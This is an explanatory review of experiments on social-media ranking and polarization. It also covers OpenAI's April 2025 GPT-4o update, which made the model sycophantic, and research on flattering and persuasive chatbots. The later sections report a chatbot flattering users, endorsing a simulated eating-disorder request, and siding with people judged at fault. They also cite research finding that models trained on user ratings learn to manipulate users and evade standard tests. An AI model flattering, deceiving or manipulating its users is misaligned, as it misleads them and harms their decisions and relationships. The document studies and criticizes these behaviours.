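In a model by Germano and colleagues, a post gains popularity when people click on it and gains more when they also like or share it. They assume that people with extreme political views share more readily than moderates, so giving shares more weight moves extreme posts up the ranking, where more people see and share them. This feedback loop raises engagement, misinformation and polarization together. The supply of posts is fixed, so the model leaves out adaptation by publishers and shows only the effects of a measure that is poor from the start. The model also implies that the same weighting can improve information on subjects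 where moderates share as readily as everyone else, such as restaurant reviews.

They then looked for the predicted effect in surveys. In Italy, they compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who did not, before and after January 2018. The share describing themselves as something other than centrist, centre-left or centre-right rose by 4.6 percentage points more among the internet users, against an overall average of 36%. Affective polarization, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards others, also rose more among the internet users. The article's text gives this extra increase as 0.9 standard deviations, but its table implies about 0.12.

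Italy held a general election in March 2018, which could have affected the two groups differently. The estimates grow when Germano and colleagues leave out January to March, but the dispute over forming a government continued after March. The Italian survey data also don't identify Facebook users. In the team's American data, the share of people calling themselves very liberal or very conservative rose by 4 to 7 points more among Facebook users than among users of other social media. That estimate comes from six surveys over three and a half years. The same pattern would appear if moderates left Facebook after its privacy scandal in March 2018. Experiments that change what individual users see are a better test of effects on attitudes.

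In a much larger study, *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025) analysed about 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news organizations in six countries, including Poland and Spain. Negative posts were less common than other posts and drew less engagement. But the data begin in January 2020, two years after the ranking change, and most of the posts date from after Facebook stopped counting angry reactions. The study also covers news organizations rather than political parties, so the Polish and Spanish accounts from 2019 could still be accurate.

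### Whether the change achieved its aims

The change helped Facebook's business for a while. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but according to a note that Metz cites, people spent more time looking at their News Feeds. Both can be true if people watched less video elsewhere on Facebook. The benefits were uneven, and daily use on Android phones fell in India. By September 2018 Facebook was mixing more video back into the feed in 11 countries. Early in 2019 its ranking team concluded that pursuing MSI no longer increased how often people opened the app.

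There is less evidence that people's time became more valuable. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, which supports the original idea. But in repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had declined. Neither Metz nor Hagey and Horwitz report whether well-being was measured before and after the change, so Zuckerberg's main promise remains publicly untested.

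Outsiders can't settle the question with public data, because likes and shares don't show how many people saw a post. Facebook may have better evidence. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues) lists a published document titled "Surveying The 2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout". A holdout is a group of users whom a company leaves on an old system for comparison. Such a group would help show how the new formula changed an individual's feed, but not the population effect, because its members would still be reading posts that publishers had written for everyone else's ranking.

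## Experiments that changed what social media feeds show

Facebook's 2018 ranking change altered what publishers wrote. A feed can also change its readers, whose clicks then influence what they see next. Researchers have studied this loop with equations and, since 2020, by changing the feeds of thousands of people and asking them about politics afterwards. Opinions changed in only some of these experiments. The results may have differed partly because of what participants' feeds looked like beforehand.

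### The loop between a user and a recommender

A recommender is software that picks posts, videos or products for each user. Suppose that a user's political opinion is a number, with zero in the centre and larger numbers further out. Each week her new opinion combines her current opinion (60%), the content she saw (20%) and the leaning she started with (20%). The recommender has found that stronger posts get more clicks, so it shows her content *k* times as extreme as her current opinion. If *x* stands for the opinion and *n* for the week, then

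$$x_{n+1} = 0.6\,x_n + 0.2\,k\,x_n + 0.2\,x_0.$$

The table follows a user who starts at 10.

| Week | k = 1 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 14.1 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 16.5 | 30 |
| 20 | 10 | 18.8 | 50 |
| 50 | 10 | 19.9 | 110 |

When *k* is 1, the feed matches her opinion, which stays the same. At 1.5, the feed pulls her opinion outward while her initial leaning pulls it back, and it settles at 20, twice as far out as it began. At 2, her initial leaning is too weak to stop the outward pull, so her opinion keeps moving outward by two points every week.

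When *k* is below 2, the resting point is $x_0/(2-k)$, which rises steeply as *k* approaches 2. At *k* = 1.9 it is 100, ten times the initial leaning. But after ten weeks, a user with that feed has reached 26.5, not far from the 30 of a user who will never settle. A ten-week experiment could easily fail to distinguish the two.

Engineers who study feedback have recently taken up such models. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi et al., 2018) describes an early one, with a single user and a simple recommender. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) gives a version in which people have no initial leaning to pull them back. Opinions run from 0 to 1, and the recommender shows content at 1 to everyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. Two users who start at 0.51 and 0.49 therefore drift to opposite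 ends. If one post in five is random, the feed draws the first user towards about 0.9 instead of 1, and she engages with it somewhat less. De Pasquale and colleagues assume that people engage only with what they agree with, but acknowledge that people also engage with posts that enrage them.

In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), Mariano and Frasca add friends who influence one another and inner beliefs that hold people back. Their platform chooses recommendations that earn as much engagement as possible, minus penalties for polarizing people (*P*), for moving them away from the opinions they would otherwise hold (*D*) and for pushing content too hard (*U*). If *E* is the weight on engagement, they prove that the loop is stable whenever

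$$P + D > \frac{E^2}{4U}.$$

A platform that doubles its weight on engagement therefore needs four times the penalties on polarization and drift to keep the same guarantee. Without that guarantee, opinions in the model can grow without limit. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) classifies such failures, including cases where no best feed exists because the platform can always improve its feed slightly.

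These papers show what a feed could do if people followed the assumed rules. The worked example uses invented weights, and opinions in it grow without limit, which real people's opinions do not.

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) tested part of the feedback loop between rankings and readers' choices on hundreds of people. Each participant saw a ranked list of up to ten news articles, clicked on one and could also highlight it, as a stand-in for liking or sharing it. Their choice moved that article up the list for later participants. In one version, everyone shared a list and highlighting an article gave it no extra boost. In the other, people on the left, in the centre and on the right had largely separate lists, and highlights counted for far more than clicks.

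In the second version, people chose more extreme articles, and the choices of left-wing and right-wing participants moved further apart. This happened because, as in the model by Germano and colleagues, participants with extreme views highlighted more often and so pushed their favourites up the list. Because both features changed at once, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. It also measured only what people read, not whether they changed their minds.

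### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest early experiments on whether feeds change people's minds took place around the 2020 US election, when Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics to alter users' feeds. One team replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. Others removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from sources that shared the user's politics, or removed political advertisements. According to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes.

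The chronological feed substantially changed the political content participants saw, and they used the platforms less. But the experiment tested only what happened when ranking stopped, and many participants had already used ranked feeds for years, so it doesn't establish that ranking has little influence on political views.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023 the social network X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some of them and added posts from other accounts. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used this option and was run without the company's help. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about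 seven weeks that summer. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest used the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. The table gives the change in percentage points, compared with people who kept their original feed.

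| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |

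Every change in the middle column is statistically significant, and none in the last column is. On an index that combines all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off left the index almost unchanged (+0.02) instead of lowering it by 0.12. About 3,760 people took part in the comparison for switching it off and only about 1,200 in the one for switching it on, so a shortage of participants can't explain the difference.

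Neither switch changed people's party identification or affective polarization. The shift in opinion seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, but the sample is too small to be sure.

### How followed accounts preserve the effect

Gauthier and colleagues compared the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would each see on the chronological and algorithmic feeds. News organizations wrote 27% of the posts on the chronological feed and 11% on the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. The share of conservative posts rose from 15% to 17%, and the share of liberal posts from 32% to 33%.

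People who switched the algorithm on began to follow some of the conservative activists it showed them. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so users keep seeing these activists after switching the algorithm off. The researchers compared the chronological feeds that participants had, or would have had, at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was nine percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. Participants who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

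The worked example shows how this could hide a large effect. Suppose that a feed with *k* = 1.5 has moved a user's opinion from 10 to 20 and now shows her content at 30. If switching the algorithm off gave her a feed that matched her own opinion, she would drop to 18 in the first week and to about 12 by the seventh. But if she now follows accounts that post at 30, the chronological feed still shows her content at 30. Her next opinion is 0.6 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 20, so a researcher who switched off her algorithm would find no effect, even though the algorithm had moved her from 10 to 20.

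This is path dependence, because the change outlasts its cause. It would also explain the null results at Meta. Switching off a ranked feed shows only how much of its influence disappears within a few weeks, so if the influence lasts, such a trial will underestimate what the ranking has done. Estimating the harm from twenty years of smoking by comparing smokers with people who quit seven weeks earlier would have the same flaw.

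Gauthier and colleagues claim only that the accounts users followed help explain why switching the algorithm on had a different effect from switching it off. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), from Hodler's employer, the University of St. Gallen, presents those accounts as the explanation. Gauthier and colleagues' caution is justified because users who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in hard news than those who had kept the default. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but people who like to control what they see might also react differently to an algorithm, and the survey did not measure that preference.

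The experiment also never switched the algorithm on and then off for the same people. That would be the most direct test of path dependence, since it would show whether the new opinions faded while the new accounts stayed.

Experiments in which people left a platform offer some indirect support, because leaving also removes the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarized. In a similar study during the 2020 election, deactivation reduced participants' reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. But leaving a platform changes much else in a person's day, so these studies can't isolate the effect of the followed accounts.

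### Moving hostile posts down the feed

A chronological feed changes the order of every post but does not remove hostile posts from accounts a user follows. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the position of particular posts on X. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their algorithmic feed to a server before they saw it. A large language model on the server checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

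In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed one of two parallel experiments. They used their feeds as usual for three days. For the next week, a browser extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for the treatment group in one experiment and inserted extra hostile posts for the treatment group in the other. The control groups kept their normal feeds. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

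| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Both intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be very small. But the two experiments had separate control groups and found effects in opposite directions, as expected, so chance is a less likely explanation. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few could have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

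Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of the changes to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. They surveyed people the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the warmer or colder feelings lasted. Anger and sadness changed while people were scrolling, but the final survey showed no lasting difference in either.

The extension had no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes, but an experiment of this size could miss a drop in engagement that would matter to X. Participants shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.2% of the posts they saw, compared with 5.0% in their control group.

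Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarization on the same platform a year earlier. The two findings are compatible because the chronological feed in their study could still contain many hostile posts, whereas the extension removed nearly all of them from the top of the feed, including those from followed accounts.

### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues tested whether such changes would work for longer and on other platforms. They held a competition for new ranking systems, chose three entries and added two systems of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied these five systems on Facebook, Reddit and X. Each of the 9,386 participants got one of the systems or kept their usual feeds. The table shows the effect on an index of affective polarization, in standard deviations.

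| System | What it did to the feed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones where liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
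| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum | −0.044 |
| All five combined | | −0.027 |

A fall of 0.027 standard deviations would move someone in the middle of the population past only about one person in a hundred. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Part of the narrowing came from cooler feelings towards their own party, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 2.1 degrees of extra warmth in Piccardi's experiment.

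The evidence for even this small effect is not strong. Stray and colleagues had registered ten main outcomes in advance. If the new rankings did nothing and the outcomes were unrelated, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% significance test. The estimates for all five systems pointed towards less polarization, which is reassuring, but all five comparisons used the same control group. If that group happened to be unusually polarized, every system would appear to reduce polarization. Of the 16,823 people who answered the first survey, only 3,739 answered the last, although the researchers found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups. The similar results from Piccardi's experiment make it more likely that the effect is real.

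Stray and colleagues found no significant change in well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

The new rankings reduced the time participants spent on Facebook by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12 seconds, but increased it on X by 19 seconds. Changing a ranking that maximizes time spent should reduce that time, so the increase suggests that X's own ranking did not maximize it. However, Diverse Approval's users spent less time on X.

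Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on average. This was mostly due to Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow, sometimes in place of posts they may have valued. Add News was also one of the two systems that clearly reduced polarization, so a platform that adopted it might annoy some users. The other, which moved insults and outrage down in the feed, did not make people's experience significantly worse.

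Six months is long enough for users to get used to a new feed, which in the industry's experience takes about three months. Stray and colleagues note that affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year, so a drop of 1.5 degrees would reverse two and a half years of that rise. But if the rise continued at the same rate after a single drop of this size, polarization would return to its old level in another two and a half years.

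### What scattered participants cannot reveal

The participants in all these field experiments were a tiny fraction of the platforms' users. Most of their friends kept their usual feeds, and politicians and newspapers kept writing for everyone else. The experiments therefore measured how a changed feed affects individual users, and changing everyone's feed might have a larger or smaller effect.

Suppose that a new ranking narrows the gap between a user's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees, and that each degree of change among her friends moves her by another *s* degrees. In a trial with scattered participants, her friends don't change, so the researchers measure 1.5. If everybody gets the new ranking, the total change *T* also includes the influence of her friends:

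$$T = 1.5 + sT, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T = \frac{1.5}{1-s}.$$

If *s* is 0.3, the total is 2.1 degrees, and the trial misses almost a third of it. If people instead react against their friends and *s* is −0.3, the total is about 1.2 degrees.

Stray and colleagues think their trial underestimated the effect. Related experiments indicate that less polarized users share less polarizing material, so their friends would see less of it. The extension also worked only on computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones. Extending the ranking to phones would very probably increase its effect. The researchers also think that prominent users, including politicians and journalists, would write more constructive posts if the ranking rewarded such posts.

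That last expectation is less certain. Facebook had similar hopes in 2018, yet some political parties said the new ranking pushed them to attack opponents. If a language model ranks posts higher for sounding compassionate, some writers will learn to sound compassionate while attacking the same opponents. Others might take their angriest followers to another platform. In either case, a trial with few users would overestimate the effect of using the ranking for everyone.

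The experiment on X has a similar limitation, because the comparison misses any effect the algorithm had on both groups. If the algorithm made the whole conversation on X more conservative, the true effect is larger than the measured one. If its conservative tilt provoked liberals into posting more, the true effect could be smaller.

Simulations can cover an entire network, but they rely on assumptions about how people react. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) fitted a model to Italian Twitter users who retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022, then simulated giving between 10% and 100% of them a chronological feed. It measured how much users retweeted, how widely each user spread their retweets across accounts, and segregation, meaning how far the audiences of different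 accounts formed separate clusters. Segregation fell in every simulation when all users had the chronological feed, and in 86% of simulations when only 10% had it.

A debate could in principle become less divided into camps while everyone's opinions stayed the same, so a survey of individual attitudes would not detect such a change. But the model takes the posts of politicians and news outlets from the historical record, so these producers can't adapt to the new feed. Simulated users can stop retweeting an account but can't start retweeting a new one. Pisani and colleagues thus show how an effect might grow with coverage when producers don't react, and leave open how they would react.

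Real experiments at that scale are hard to arrange. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that browser extensions change only what one user sees, and that companies rarely let outsiders do more. It recommends open networks such as Bluesky, where outside researchers can build and run feeds. Researchers there could vary the share of each community that is offered a new feed, as Altmann and colleagues did with job-search advice in Denmark, from nobody in some communities to just over half the members of others and nearly all members of the rest. That would help show how friends affect one another, provided the communities don't overlap much. Producers would be harder to study, because a newspaper that writes for the whole network has little reason to change its posts for one community.

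## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

The feed experiments reached a few thousand volunteers at a time, but a company that updates its chatbot can change the advice given to all its users within a day. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The release finished the next day. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice is called sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and later published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

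### How approval entered the training

The longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company updates a model. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good answers. The model then writes its own answers, and several reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. Further training makes the model more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

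The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had a good reason to use it, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the new signal, combined with changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

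A small model shows how harmless-looking changes can add up to a harmful one. Let *a* be how agreeable the chatbot is, from 0 to 10. The main signal is best satisfied at 2 and subtracts *p* times the squared distance from 2, while users' ratings add *u* for each point of agreeableness. Training looks for the highest total:

$$ua - p(a-2)^2, \qquad\text{which is highest at}\qquad a = 2 + \frac{u}{2p}.$$

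| Change | *u* | *p* | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Ratings count double | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Main signal counts half | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 0.5 | 6 |

In an invented example, either change alone raises agreeableness by one point, but both together raise it by three. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

### Why the update passed its tests

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the new model on fixed sets of questions, with generally good results. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with those of users on the old version. But the comparison used thumbs ratings, stated preferences and usage, and the company had just trained the model to earn thumbs-ups. A good score was therefore likely whether or not the advice had improved. Facebook had the same problem when it judged a proposed fix to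 its ranking by the number of interactions.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, a risk the company had been discussing for some time. None of OpenAI's pre-release checks tested for sycophancy either. The company had to choose between a few people's impressions and a large set of favourable measurements, and it launched the update. The AI newsletter Interconnects sympathises with the difficulty, noting that new models are often strange in ways that are hard to pin down and that the other checks amounted to hundreds of signals.

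### How the update was stopped

Users soon began posting examples. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, describes one user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which it supplied. OpenAI monitored user feedback and internal data over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

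The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) wrote on 30 April that several journalists had already contacted him about the update. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and thanked the people who had spoken up. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behavioural problems block a release even when users' ratings were good.

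This balancing feedback worked within days because the fault was obvious. People needed no expertise to see that praising starvation was wrong, and because every user had the same version, examples accumulated quickly. OpenAI's accounts don't show how much public complaints mattered compared with its internal data, but both became available only after the full release.

### What flattering advice does to people

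The update was in use too briefly for anyone to measure its effects on users' lives. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiments on sycophantic advice. The researchers first tested 11 leading models, including GPT-4o, on 11,587 questions and statements. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. One test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and the models sided with those writers 51% of the time.

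Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read an answer that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. One of these experiments also varied how warm the answer sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that either flattered them or did not. The flattering chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. The table gives the effect of approval, compared with disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale.

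| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, source varied | Real quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

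In the live chat, willingness to repair fell by about 10% (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.75 points). The smaller effect there makes sense, since people already have views about their own quarrels. Neither a machine-like tone nor knowing that an AI had written the answer protected participants. In messages to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

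These results compare approval with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery and how much from criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. In their experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This weakens the case that flattery alone causes the harm, but it doesn't directly contradict the earlier results because the two teams measured different things. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often took neutral answers as approval, so a neutral chatbot might have some of the same effect.

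Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some discussed personal problems in 12 conversations with a chatbot that flattered them, stayed neutral or challenged them, while others had no chatbot. By the end, the flattered group was nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. Flattered participants were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people.

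Flattery had no significant effect on three of the study's four main outcomes: how well participants felt other people understood them, how humble they were about their own opinions, and whether they thought themselves better than average. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effects of everyday use may be smaller. They used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and people may react differently to newer models.

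### The approval loop, and a slower drift

The April incident suggests a reinforcing loop. Users reward agreement, and training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable. This changes what users expect, so they reward agreement even more.

The evidence for the first step is strong. It includes the quality ratings in Cheng's experiments and the finding in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that confirms their mistake to one that corrects it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot, unlabeled, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They mostly chose it because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose the other chatbots to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

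Simulations support the second step. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) showed that models trained on simulated users' ratings can learn to manipulate those users, and that standard tests may miss the manipulation.

The third step is the least certain. In the three-week study, participants felt increasingly understood by the flattering chatbot, though it remembered nothing from earlier conversations. In a separate experiment with 592 people, one flattering conversation made them expect that a friend or relative would take slightly more effort to understand them. People's standards may therefore shift, but none of these experiments tested whether people who are used to flattery later rate a franker model lower.

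The loop may also weaken as flattery increases. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller and newer OpenAI model. One version had instructions to put accuracy first, one to be mildly agreeable, and one to be strongly agreeable, while the fourth had no special instructions. The table shows how three of the versions did on standard tests.

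| Version | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accurate when the user kept objecting |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly agreeable | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they did not rate the strongly agreeable version significantly higher than the ordinary one, so a developer who trains on ratings might gain little by making a model more agreeable than the ordinary version. The version people talked to had no significant effect on how often they changed their opinions. With about 50 people per version, though, the study could have missed small differences.

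The same results suggest that users would be slow to notice a gradual drift. Users gave about the same ratings to an ordinary model and one that almost always gives in to pressure, even though the two differ enormously in accuracy. Many of Cheng's participants called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair". Some people recognize the problem, and *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes users who blame it on training that rewards approval. But someone who sees only their own conversations has little to compare them with.

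Suppose that people complain only if a new version is at least two points more agreeable than the one before. In the earlier example, a jump from 3 to 6 would cause an outcry, while three updates of one point each would reach the same level without one. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, so such a drift was possible. A test for sycophancy would catch it if the company compared each version with a fixed standard rather than only with the previous version. Such tests don't guarantee a frank model. A year or so after OpenAI promised them, GPT-5.4-mini still abandoned many correct answers under pressure, although the company's larger models may do better.

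### The protest at GPT-4o's removal

In August 2025 users pushed OpenAI in the opposite direction. The company launched GPT-5 on 7 August and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users with no transition period. Many found the new model cold. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Others said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*.

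A day after the launch, chief executive Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. Willison recorded at the time that all paying users could choose it again by 12 August. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the feedback about GPT-4o had "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to new controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

A fairly small group may have caused this change. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English #Keep4o posts on X from the nine days around the launch, which came from only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it, for instance in creative work. Lai argues that the sudden loss of choice turned these private complaints into a collective protest. Hundreds of millions of other users didn't post under the hashtag, and we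 can't infer from this which model they preferred.

OpenAI kept to some decisions despite users' objections. Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that, from September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. That figure understates the model's popularity if it includes free users, who couldn't select it. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision, despite a campaign from which Wu collected 61,846 public posts up to March 2026.

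### Whether a developer should listen to its users

Both episodes support the view that responsiveness to users makes a chatbot safer. Within days of the April update, users helped expose a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed. In August, OpenAI learned from users' complaints how people relied on GPT-4o day to day, knowledge that resembles the local knowledge Hayek thought no planner could collect. A developer that ignored its users would have made the same mistakes and taken longer to find them.

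But listening to users had also helped cause the April fault. Users can give a thumbs-up in a second, without a reason, and often do so before acting on the advice. A public complaint takes more thought, and other people can check it. Complaints are also biased, though, because they come from the users who care most. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who warned that tuning a model to users' emotions can lead them to fight its removal, and who considered that attachment itself a safety concern. A protest to keep a model is therefore weak evidence that the model is good for the protesters, although some also had practical reasons.

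In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with advice that people come to regret. But participants in the three-week study kept rating the flattering chatbot as more helpful than the neutral one, so waiting longer before asking users may not be enough. User ratings also leave out other people affected by the advice, such as someone who never receives an apology after a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues recommend that developers train models for long-term social outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction, and that regulators consider requiring tests for sycophancy before release. Such tests could penalize a model for siding with a user who is clearly in the wrong, even if that user would have given the answer a thumbs-up.

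## Experiments on how far chatbots change political views

Since late 2024, researchers have paid tens of thousands of people to discuss politics with chatbots instructed to persuade them. On average, the chatbots succeeded. But few people have such debates outside a study, and when a chatbot had to wait for users to bring up the subject, it changed their views very little. A chatbot's effect on the views of millions of users depends on how often political subjects come up and whether it pushes everyone in the same direction.

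### Nine minutes of argument

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. The model argued for a set position on one of 707 issues, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. After conversations averaging nine minutes, participants were 9.4 points closer to the model's position than the control group was. Among those who had disagreed at the start, the difference was 15.2 points.

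Points on this scale measure how much a person agrees with the statement, not the percentage of people who agree. Someone who moves from 46 to 55 has gone from disagreeing to agreeing, while someone who moves from 20 to 29 still disagrees.

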